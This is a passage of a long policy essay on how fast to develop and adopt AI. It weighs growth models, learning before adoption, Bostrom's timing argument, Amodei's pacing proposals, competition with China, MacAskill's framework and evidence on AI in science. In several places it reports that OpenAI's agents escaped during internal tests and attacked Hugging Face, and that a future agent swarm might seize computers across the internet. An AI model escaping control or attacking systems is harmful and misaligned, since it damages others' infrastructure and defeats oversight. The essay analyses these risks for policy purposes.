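If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g / δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI at all, whichever coefficient is right. An answer that ranges from zero to 40 years can't guide policy directly, but it helps explain why sensible people disagree so much, especially if some are poorer than others. With a coefficient of 2, someone with average American consumption should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes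 half as much should accept up to 4%.

The annual risk in this model is constant, but Jones points out that safety research might reduce it, which would be a reason to wait. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends his model, and a 2025 correction to it found cases in which the best choice is to pause before using AI. Another post there, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that people who care only about themselves should be willing to accept a larger risk.

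### If the disaster only makes people poorer

Jones's model can cover a moderate catastrophe if we replace extinction with a disaster that permanently cuts everyone's consumption by a fraction L. His paper does not include this extension.

With logarithmic utility, a year of AI adds g to utility, and the disaster subtracts −ln(1 − L). Stopping is worthwhile only if the expected loss is larger than the gain:

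δ × −ln(1 − L) > g, or L > 1 − e^(−g/δ)

With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the loss has to exceed 99.995%. The average American's consumption would have to fall from $40,000 to less than $2 a year, and people would starve long before that. With a coefficient of 2, the condition becomes L > g / (g + δ), so the loss has to exceed 91%.

| Annual chance of the disaster | Loss needed to justify stopping, logarithmic utility | Loss needed, coefficient of 2 |
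|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.995% | 91% |
| 2% | 99.3% | 83% |
| 10% | 63% | 50% |

Even the last row requires a permanent loss about twice as deep as the one Greece suffered after the financial crisis. The thresholds are so high because an economy that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years, so it can make up for nearly any setback. If AI adds only one percentage point of growth, a 1% annual risk gives the same thresholds as the last row. People who expect modest benefits from AI should therefore be more cautious about a given risk than people who expect enormous benefits. But Jones also thinks the dangers are probably greatest if AI is powerful enough to bring such benefits.

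Including deaths makes little difference. Jones treats a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. On that basis, a 1% annual chance of a disaster that kills 1% of humanity (80 million people) counts as a 0.01% annual chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, people should then run the AI for about 50 years, and the disaster would have a 39% chance of happening in that time. Jones acknowledges that many people don't see the two risks as equivalent. But they usually think extinction is worse than its death toll alone would make it, which gives no extra reason to prevent disasters with survivors.

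Average consumption also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The owners of an AI company might collect most of the growth while people in another country suffer the disaster. Average consumption could also be high in a police state. These are good reasons not to treat the thresholds as advice, but they don't show how much growth would be worth giving up, so a case for going slowly because of moderate harms needs another argument.

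### Waiting in order to learn

In Jones's basic model, people know the risk from the start and only decide when to stop. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman study a technology whose dangers society can learn about over time. They find that society should usually adopt it slowly at first and then faster.

In this example with invented numbers, a country could put AI in charge of its power grid. If the system works, it will save $10 billion a year for the next 20 years. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case it will save nothing and do $300 billion of permanent damage.

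| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt it everywhere now | $100 billion |
| Wait two years while tests reveal any flaw | $144 billion |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, then adopt it | $84 billion |
| Use it in a tenth of the country for two years, which reveals any flaw | $140 billion |

Adopting the system now is better than never adopting it, but waiting for the tests is better still. Waiting costs $16 billion in expected savings and avoids $60 billion in expected damage. This argument works for moderate catastrophes because it doesn't require the disaster to outweigh all the benefits of AI. People give up only the benefits they would have had during the tests.

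Waiting makes sense only if the damage would be hard to reverse. If engineers could repair it for $10 billion, adopting the system now would be worth $158 billion and waiting would be a mistake. A translation app and a grid controller therefore need different treatment, even if they run on the same model. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors.

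Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies will tend to adopt AI too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage. They also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Rapid progress is usually a reason to hurry, but it also increases what people could lose if they depend on the technology before they understand it.

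Their case for delay is much weaker if people learn little without using the technology, as in the third row. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises this objection from economist Joshua Gans. For example, it is hard to find out whether AI will replace workers until companies use it, so slowing research and adoption would also delay the answer. Gans's argument also depends on whether people can withdraw or fix AI after they start using it. If they can't, they may learn about a harm too late to act on it.

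Tests can measure some dangers in advance, as in OpenAI's cyber tests and the laboratory trial with beginners. A delay that allows time for more such tests could be very valuable. But no one could have learned from a laboratory test how a decade of ranked feeds would affect a country's politics.

Limited use, as in the last row, is often a good compromise. A grid operator, for example, can try a system in one region first. But small trials can miss harms that appear only when nearly everyone adopts a technology. Trainees can go elsewhere if one law firm stops hiring them, but not if every firm does. For such cases, Gans (2024) recommends making adoption easier to reverse, including by changing institutions and infrastructure. A ministry that automates its decisions could start cheaply by keeping its manuals and some experienced caseworkers.

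### What waiting costs in lives

Delay looks far more harmful if AI can make people live much longer. In Jones's second model, AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start and permanently faster growth if humanity survives. With a coefficient of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. Even infinite consumption raises that limit to only 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling. But if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%.

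The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his warnings about extinction, takes this further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. In this paper he takes a person-affecting stance, counting only what happens to people who already exist, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off strengthens the case for building it early.

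Suppose, for illustration, that people alive today have 40 years left on average, or 400 if superintelligence succeeds. Building it immediately increases their expected years of life if the chance that it kills everyone is below 90%. Waiting could still be better, because it might make superintelligence safer. If 1% of people die each year and the risk of building it now is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Safety research can easily achieve that if it is going well, but not if it has stalled.

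Timing a delay well is therefore crucial. In many of Bostrom's cases, the best plan is to move quickly until a system is capable of superintelligence, then pause briefly before using it fully, when researchers have the actual system to study. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For example, if companies stopped training but kept buying chips, their AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended.

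In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. One good reason to object is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which has no weight in a person-affecting calculation. In his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom concedes that he leaves out important factors, including reducing existential risk for its own sake.

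The comparison with surgery also fits most causes of moderate catastrophe poorly. A recommender system or an automated benefits office can do great harm without offering anyone an extra century of life. Bostrom's argument supports accepting risks from systems that could plausibly lead to life-extending cures, but not from every AI product.

### When a safety measure does harm

The response to the Fukushima disaster shows that caution can kill people too. After the 2011 accident, Japan's nuclear plants stopped running, fossil fuels replaced them and electricity became more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) finds that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather.

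Their earlier paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. That comparison deserves less confidence than the basic finding, because the summary of the 2021 version leaves it out. It also doesn't prove that closing the plants was wrong, since that depends on the chance of another accident too. But the deaths from cold are a real harm that officials could easily miss, because nobody would have recorded them as caused by an energy policy.

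Japan lost a service people already relied on. The closest equivalent would be a government switching off the AI that hospitals use to read scans, when the hospitals no longer have enough radiologists. Delaying the next frontier model, by contrast, takes away nothing people have now. It could still lead to deaths by postponing a cure, but there is more time to notice the problem and change the policy.

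Legal uncertainty can also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend product liability. The fall in patents doesn't show how many patients missed out on a better implant or avoided a dangerous one. But it is a reason for caution about making AI developers pay large damages for near misses. A company might respond by making its agents safer or by abandoning a medical product that would have been safe.

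### Shut down, speed up or set a pace

Chapman's call to shut down most present AI systems depends on his belief that they do more harm than good. If he is right, the case for a shutdown is easy to make, since in Jones's model even a tiny risk is a reason to stop if AI brings no growth. But his belief has to hold for each kind of system. It is plausible for recommender systems that mainly sell advertising, and much less plausible for software that finds security flaws before criminals do. A general shutdown would also be the policy most likely to repeat the mistake made after Fukushima, because it would remove tools that people already depend on.

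Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, takes the opposite view. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that companies should build AI as fast and aggressively as they can. Existing laws already forbid most harmful uses, he wrote, and defenders can use AI against criminals. He also suspects that large companies support regulation because it would keep out smaller rivals. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, later that year, he wrote that if people stop AI from being developed, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder."

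Andreessen is right that the victims of delay are easy to ignore, because nobody can name the patients an earlier cure would have saved. But haste can also delay the benefits. Power companies cancelled many planned reactors after Three Mile Island, and an AI disaster could provoke a similar reaction. If hurrying creates a 10% chance of a disaster that stops AI development for ten years, the expected delay is one year. Someone who wants cures as soon as possible should then accept a six-month delay that removes the danger.

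In his September essay, Amodei takes a position between these two. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. This is close to Bostrom's advice on timing, although Amodei wants to slow down before superintelligence is ready to use.

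Two developments persuaded him: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a moderate catastrophe by OpenAI's financial threshold, so his case for slowing down doesn't depend on AI causing extinction.

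His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are complying.

On 30 November Amodei added proposals for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that after a large advance, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make the next one more capable. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Authorities could also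 block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

A 90-day wait would be a modest slowdown. If a new generation takes six months to build, the wait would stretch that to nine months at most, and less if researchers keep working with older models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, during which it can use a new model for safety research but not to improve its successor. Two weeks is very short, given that OpenAI took nine days just to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January or later.

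Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* identifies this use of AI to design better AI as the biggest question in the debate over pacing. A limit on it would leave existing products alone. Hospitals could keep using their current models, so the policy would avoid most of the kind of harm that followed Japan's nuclear shutdown. But it would not stop a utility from giving an existing model control of its pumps too soon.

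Critics doubt that AI companies will slow themselves down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive suggested slowing down. The November proposals partly answer him, since they would let public authorities block a model, but until Congress acts, Anthropic decides how long to wait. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

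Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection to Anthropic's plan to raise safety standards by leading the industry and letting others copy it. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and thinks its attempt to stay ahead pushes other companies to race as well. Recent releases support his concern. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after the September call, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The companies answer that they promised to slow down, not to stop.

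People also disagree about what should slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't prevent escapes during internal tests, which is how OpenAI's agents got out. It would also leave a few companies as the only users of the most capable models, which increases the danger from concentrated power.

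### If China keeps going

The most common objection to slowing down is that China might not slow down. If the United States and its allies paused alone, Chinese companies could catch up, and the same dangers would come from systems that democratic governments have less influence over. Andreessen made this argument in 2023, and Amodei shares the concern. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on the output of American ones without permission.

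This objection matters more the longer the delay. A leader can use its lead to make its models safer. A 90-day wait uses up half of a six-month lead, and a year's pause loses all of it. If the lead is as short as Narayanan and Kapoor think, one country has little room for a long pause.

Chip controls could lengthen the US lead over China and allow a longer delay, but they also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei is asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. That gives Chinese officials an obvious reason to suspect his motives, though they might still accept if they fear losing control of their own systems. Alberto also reports that Donald Trump rejected the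 slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins.

Restricted chips may also be reaching China despite the controls. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply them. In November members of both parties in Congress pushed for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. If China can get enough chips anyway, the United States has less time for caution than the official restrictions suggest.

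Competition with China is a much weaker argument against caution in domestic uses of AI. If Germany tests a grid controller in one region before installing it everywhere, German companies pay a little more for electricity and China gains almost nothing. The same applies to welfare offices and hospitals. A government can wait and learn in all these places without anyone else's agreement, but this is much harder with its army.

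## Which future to steer toward, and by what route

A country could avoid war, an engineered epidemic and dictatorship as AI spreads and still miss most of the good that the wealth from AI makes possible. It also has to choose how to pursue that wealth, and each route exposes it to different moderate catastrophes.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that people who care about the long-term future have concentrated too much on survival. His series of essays, partly written with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell, uses a simple model:

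value of the future = S × F

S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe. F is how good the future will be on average if it does, as a share of the best future humanity could realistically reach. On the same scale, an existential catastrophe counts as roughly zero.

MacAskill's example, which is close to his own views, puts S at 80% and F at 10%. The future is then worth 8% of the best one. Removing all existential risk would raise that to 10%. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

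The ratio depends heavily on the two inputs. If S is 65% and F is 50%, improving surviving futures could gain only about twice as much as preventing catastrophe. If S is 20% and F stays at 50%, preventing catastrophe could gain four times as much as improving surviving futures.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think F is low because societies make terrible moral mistakes without noticing. For most of history, people accepted slavery and the subjugation of women, and sometimes even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Today farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery. A few such mistakes could ruin an otherwise good future. If a future's value is the product of ten factors, and people get each one 80% right, that future is only about 11% as good as the best possible one.

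Even a future that sounds ideal could fall short in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace on a restored Earth. This society might still lose most of the possible value if it mistreated conscious digital minds, which could vastly outnumber people. It might also do so by staying small, since a galaxy could support billions of times as many good lives. The argument about size assumes that more happy lives make the world better, a view many people reject.

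Their way of measuring value also leads them to a conclusion that is hard to accept, that we should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this isn't obvious, and add that taking such a gamble with other people's lives could still be wrong. A sceptic could reply that F looks so small mainly because MacAskill compares everything with a best future that nobody can describe. But his more modest point, that survivors can still waste their opportunities, doesn't depend on a figure of 10%.

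The model also gives a reason to prevent disasters that humanity would survive. MacAskill thinks a catastrophe that killed billions could destroy existing democracies and leave people less trusting and less open to other moral views. If it lowered F from 10% to 8%, an invented figure, the loss would be 1.6% of the best future, nearly as much as the gain from removing all existential risk in his example. The historical evidence for his worry is mixed. West Germany and Japan, for example, became stable democracies after the Second World War.

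A society that narrowly avoids a catastrophe may have deeper problems. In an example by MacAskill and Trammell, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. If people discover that they have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that their world is badly run, and the expected F falls from 10% to 1.9%. They would therefore have good reason to remove the danger and also repair whatever institutions had let it grow.

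Reducing the risk of extinction can make the future worse overall. *Against Maxipok* gives the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction by terrorists from 1% to zero, but would make all of the future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian rule. On these numbers, people should refuse it. The example is an argument against Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" principle, that people should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi make the full case against the principle in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). One commenter objected that Bostrom had offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. A few cases where it fails don't show that another rule would usually work better.

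### Steering without a blueprint

MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that nobody knows how to raise F, which is why he claims only that work on flourishing is about as important as work on survival. People also disagree about what a good future is. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

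In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate state he calls viatopia, from which society could find its way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He gives the example of a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but does know that a good education will help. A society in viatopia would have wealth, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and make its big decisions through open debate.

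MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it, but later generations are usually appalled by the design. Others, including the philosopher Karl Popper, would solve urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this piecemeal approach is too limited for a period when many huge problems arrive together, because it doesn't help people decide whether to hurry towards cures or slow down and become wiser first.

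Aiming for viatopia can lead to different decisions from solving problems one by one, and laws with an expiry date are a good example. Suppose courts face a series of disputes about whether AI systems can own property. A legislature that wanted only to end the disputes could pass a permanent law, while one that wanted to keep its options open would make the law lapse after 20 years unless a later legislature renewed it. MacAskill recommends this for decisions that people aren't yet wise enough to make permanently. His precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite project, which began under temporary agreements that helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years. He concedes that governments might waste a lot of effort competing for influence each time a renewal came up.

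The same reader suggested that markets could steer society toward a good future, as long as governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. The reply was that a market can be efficient, in the sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing, while billions of people remain poor. Preventing that poverty would depend largely on redistribution, especially if AI reduces the value of people's labour, since many would then have little to sell.

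Viatopia isn't neutral between moral views, because it requires letting rival ideas compete, and a government that believes it already knows the one true way to live has no reason to allow that. But most governments at least say they want wealth, knowledge and peace. Viatopia should therefore be easier to agree on than any detailed plan for the future, though harder than a promise not to destroy the world.

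### Four routes

*Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) says that even scientists find it harder than before to be hopeful about AI. It cites fake media, deadlier warfare and the industry's demand for energy, among other harms. Four writers have described in some detail what they would build, not just what to avoid.

Chapman wants faster science without powerful AI. He thinks people already know how to speed science up, mainly by removing institutional obstacles. He would also study what exceptional scientists do differently, teach it to others, and encourage the small, intense communities that have often produced breakthroughs. Fluidity's *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?* (2024) gives his reason for starting with exceptional scientists. People who predict what a superintelligent AI could discover rely on a theory of how intelligence leads to discoveries, and they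 could test that theory on the best human scientists. His likeable future is meaningful as well as prosperous.

There is some evidence for his approach. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found that American biologists whose funder supported them for years and tolerated early failure produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similar scientists on ordinary government grants. In 2020 Fast Grants, a private programme, decided on most applications for COVID-19 research within 48 hours. In a later survey, 64% of the recipients who replied said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, although grateful recipients may exaggerate.

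In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes allowing powerful AI but keeping it as a tool. He thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: high autonomy, broad generality and very high capability. In his view, a system with only one of them, such as a program that plays Go brilliantly but does nothing else, is relatively safe. A system with two needs careful management, and he thinks nobody should build one with all three until its makers can guarantee that it is safe. To do that, they would have to quantify the chance of failure and justify the figure, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. For example, programmers might prove mathematically that a person can always switch a system off.

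Aguirre admits that cures would take longer on his route, but thinks the wait is worth it because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later. Bostrom gives delay much more weight because people who died in the meantime would miss those benefits. Aguirre also expected tools to be manageable if they stayed about as capable as the best systems of early 2025. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were general, skilled at hacking and able to work for days with little direction, so governments that followed his plan now would probably have to restrict existing systems as well as future ones.

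Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, cares more about which technologies are developed first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. He would speed up vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He argues that where defence is easy, small communities can look after themselves without a powerful protector that might turn on them. In a 2025 follow-up he favoured making people liable for the harm their AI causes. If liability wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power for AI by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

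His proposal is a version of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom suggested the idea in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). The paper distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it, or replace it. For instance, researchers who study a deadly virus could work in a better-sealed laboratory, develop a vaccine, or switch to a harmless virus that behaves similarly.

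Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous technology will arrive in five years and the defence against it in nine, and that each year in between carries a 5% chance of disaster. The total chance of disaster over those four years is about 19%. Delaying both technologies by two years leaves it at 19%, because the gap is the same. Bringing only the defence forward by two years cuts it to about 10%. A general slowdown therefore helps only if defenders catch up during the delay.

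But people often can't tell in advance which technologies will protect them. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". There might also be no good defence against some discoveries. Nielsen fears what he calls recipes for ruin, instructions so simple and cheap that a small group could use them to cause a catastrophe. If he is right, Chapman's route is risky too, because faster science would lead people to those recipes sooner, even without AI.

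Amodei's route relies on AI much more than the other three. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could plan experiments, direct laboratories and invent new methods. He predicted that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He wanted democracies to stay ahead of their rivals in AI, use it to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they cooperated. He has since called for slower development of the most capable systems, but he still expects AI to make most of the discoveries.

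| Route | What people would build | Who would decide | Moderate harms it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's reformed science | better-run research, narrow AI for technical tasks | scientists, funders, the public | engineered disease, war, harm from AI built elsewhere |
| Aguirre's tool AI | capable systems that people direct, with proven limits | governments that restrict computing power | misuse, persuasion, job loss, concentrated power |
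| Buterin's defensive acceleration | vaccines, clean air, secure software | many independent developers, with courts to settle liability | job loss, attacks that have no good defence, misuse of open tools |
| Amodei's AI-led progress | very capable general AI, developed at a limited pace | AI companies and democratic governments | escaped agents, job loss, concentrated power, an arms race |

Aguirre acknowledges most of the dangers in his row, and his remedies include a basic income, public ownership of part of the AI industry, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. His route would reduce the danger from escaped agents the most. But somebody would have to enforce its worldwide limit on computing power, and an authority strong enough to do that might be hard to remove, like the world government in *Against Maxipok*. An expiry date would help here too.

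Amodei's plan concentrates power in a different place. Even if his company's AI obeyed every instruction, the result would depend on who gave the instructions. Nielsen makes this point about obedient AI in general. He thinks the power a system confers matters more than whether a person or the system itself uses it, which is close to Chapman's view.

Buterin's route is the easiest to combine with the others, since clean air and secure software are useful whether AI development is fast or slow. It helps least with job loss, because vaccines and secure phones don't replace lost wages.

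### Does AI speed up science?

Chapman and Amodei disagree about facts as well as values. Chapman thinks AI probably wouldn't speed up science, because discoveries depend more on experiments, practical skill and good institutions than on raw intelligence. If he is right, Amodei's route takes large risks for little benefit, but Chapman's own route gives up cures if he is wrong.

Mathematics is the easiest field to judge, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. Anyone can verify the new method by doing the algebra.

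Other announcements have been wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, explained that GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

A few months later, in January 2026, AI did solve one. People used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, to obtain a proof of Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved it more or less autonomously. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But a Lean check can't show that the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. Erdős had worded this problem loosely, so people still had to decide which version was worth solving.

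AI has become much better at mathematics since then, and developers have announced more ambitious proofs. A proof deserves much more confidence if it has been formalized in Lean, with the theorem stated correctly, than if only the company has checked it. But Chapman's doubt already looks mistaken for mathematics, which doesn't depend on slow experiments such as growing cells.

Biology is harder to assess. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did extremely well in blind comparisons with laboratory measurements, and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Hassabis describing this as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That works out to about five years of a student's work for each of some 200 million proteins. Nobody would have spent five years on most of them, so the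 quote greatly overstates the time AlphaFold saved.

AI has also helped to produce a promising drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that acts on that target. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial of the drug in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was small and mainly tested safety, so a larger one has to confirm the benefit.

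Claims about AI systems that do whole research projects have much weaker support. Blekhman reports that early users of one such system, Kosmos, estimated that it does the equivalent of six months of research in a day. In the developers' evaluation, outside scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports to be accurate, but only 58% of those that combined several findings into an interpretation. A researcher who has to find the errors saves less time than the early users' estimate suggests.

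Even when AI helps individual scientists, science as a whole may not go faster. *How AI could slow scientific progress* describes a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists publish more papers without a matching rise in progress. AI could make this worse by making papers easier to write, since somebody has to read and check them. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), examined about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, so the study can't show how much of their extra output AI caused.

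The slowest step also limits how much AI can speed up medicine. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including six years of clinical trials. If AI did all the other work instantly, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the total to about 14 months, including the time it takes to see whether patients get better.

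Amodei knows about these delays and expects a tenfold speed-up anyway. He thinks much of biology's progress has come from a few discoveries, often new ways to measure things, and that AI could make more of them. AI could also choose better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI cut that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many treatments, even if each took as long as before. Nielsen takes a middle position. He expects superintelligent AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks and speed science up greatly, but also expects new ones to appear.

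So far the evidence from biology shows that AI makes some steps faster, but not that cures as a whole are arriving sooner. It may be too early to tell, since a drug designed in 2025 would normally still be in trials. Much of the strongest evidence also comes from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which Chapman's programme allows, so it supports narrow AI more than Amodei's "country of geniuses". The results in mathematics support Amodei more, because general models helped to produce them.

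### A test case: AI for vaccine design

If a health ministry spent $500 million on AI that designs vaccines, the time saved would depend on the disease. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Better design software could have saved at most those two days, although Moderna relied on years of earlier research into related viruses. But researchers have looked for an effective HIV vaccine for about 40 years, and a model that found a good design could save a great deal of time.

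Chapman could support the project if the model did only this technical task. He would probably want more of the money to go to laboratories and to approving good studies faster. Aguirre would also fund the model as a tool, with scientists choosing which designs to make. He would refuse to fund an autonomous agent that could order DNA and run a laboratory by itself.

Buterin would see vaccines as a clear case of defensive technology. He would want many countries to be able to make them, and would also fund clean air and early detection, which work before a vaccine exists. Amodei would fund the specialised model too, but would expect more from general AI that could read all the research, propose new experiments and improve its own methods.

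All four could therefore agree on a specialised model whose designs people test, together with trial sites and factories that are ready before an outbreak. The trial sites and factories are the safest investment, because they would have saved time in 2020 and would be worth having even if AI contributed very little.

Buterin and Aguirre would disagree about who should get to use the model. A system that predicts how a virus could escape the immune system would help scientists design a longer-lasting vaccine, but it could also show an attacker which changes to make. Buterin prefers decentralised technology, so he would probably want to share the model widely, while Aguirre wants strict limits on releasing models that people could misuse. The ministry could publish the vaccine designs and let only vetted laboratories use the model. Most of the public benefit comes from the designs, so this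 would lose fairly little of it. But a few governments could then decide who gets help in an epidemic, so the ministry should promise access to laboratories in poorer countries before it builds the model.

The largest disagreement is over whether a successful tool should lead to an autonomous AI scientist. Before deciding, the ministry could have some teams develop vaccines for a harmless virus using a general AI agent that can't order materials, while other teams do the same using only the specialised model. The ministry would have little reason to accept the agent's extra risks if it didn't lead to better vaccines. If the vaccines were much better, the ministry would at least know what it would give up by refusing to use the agent.
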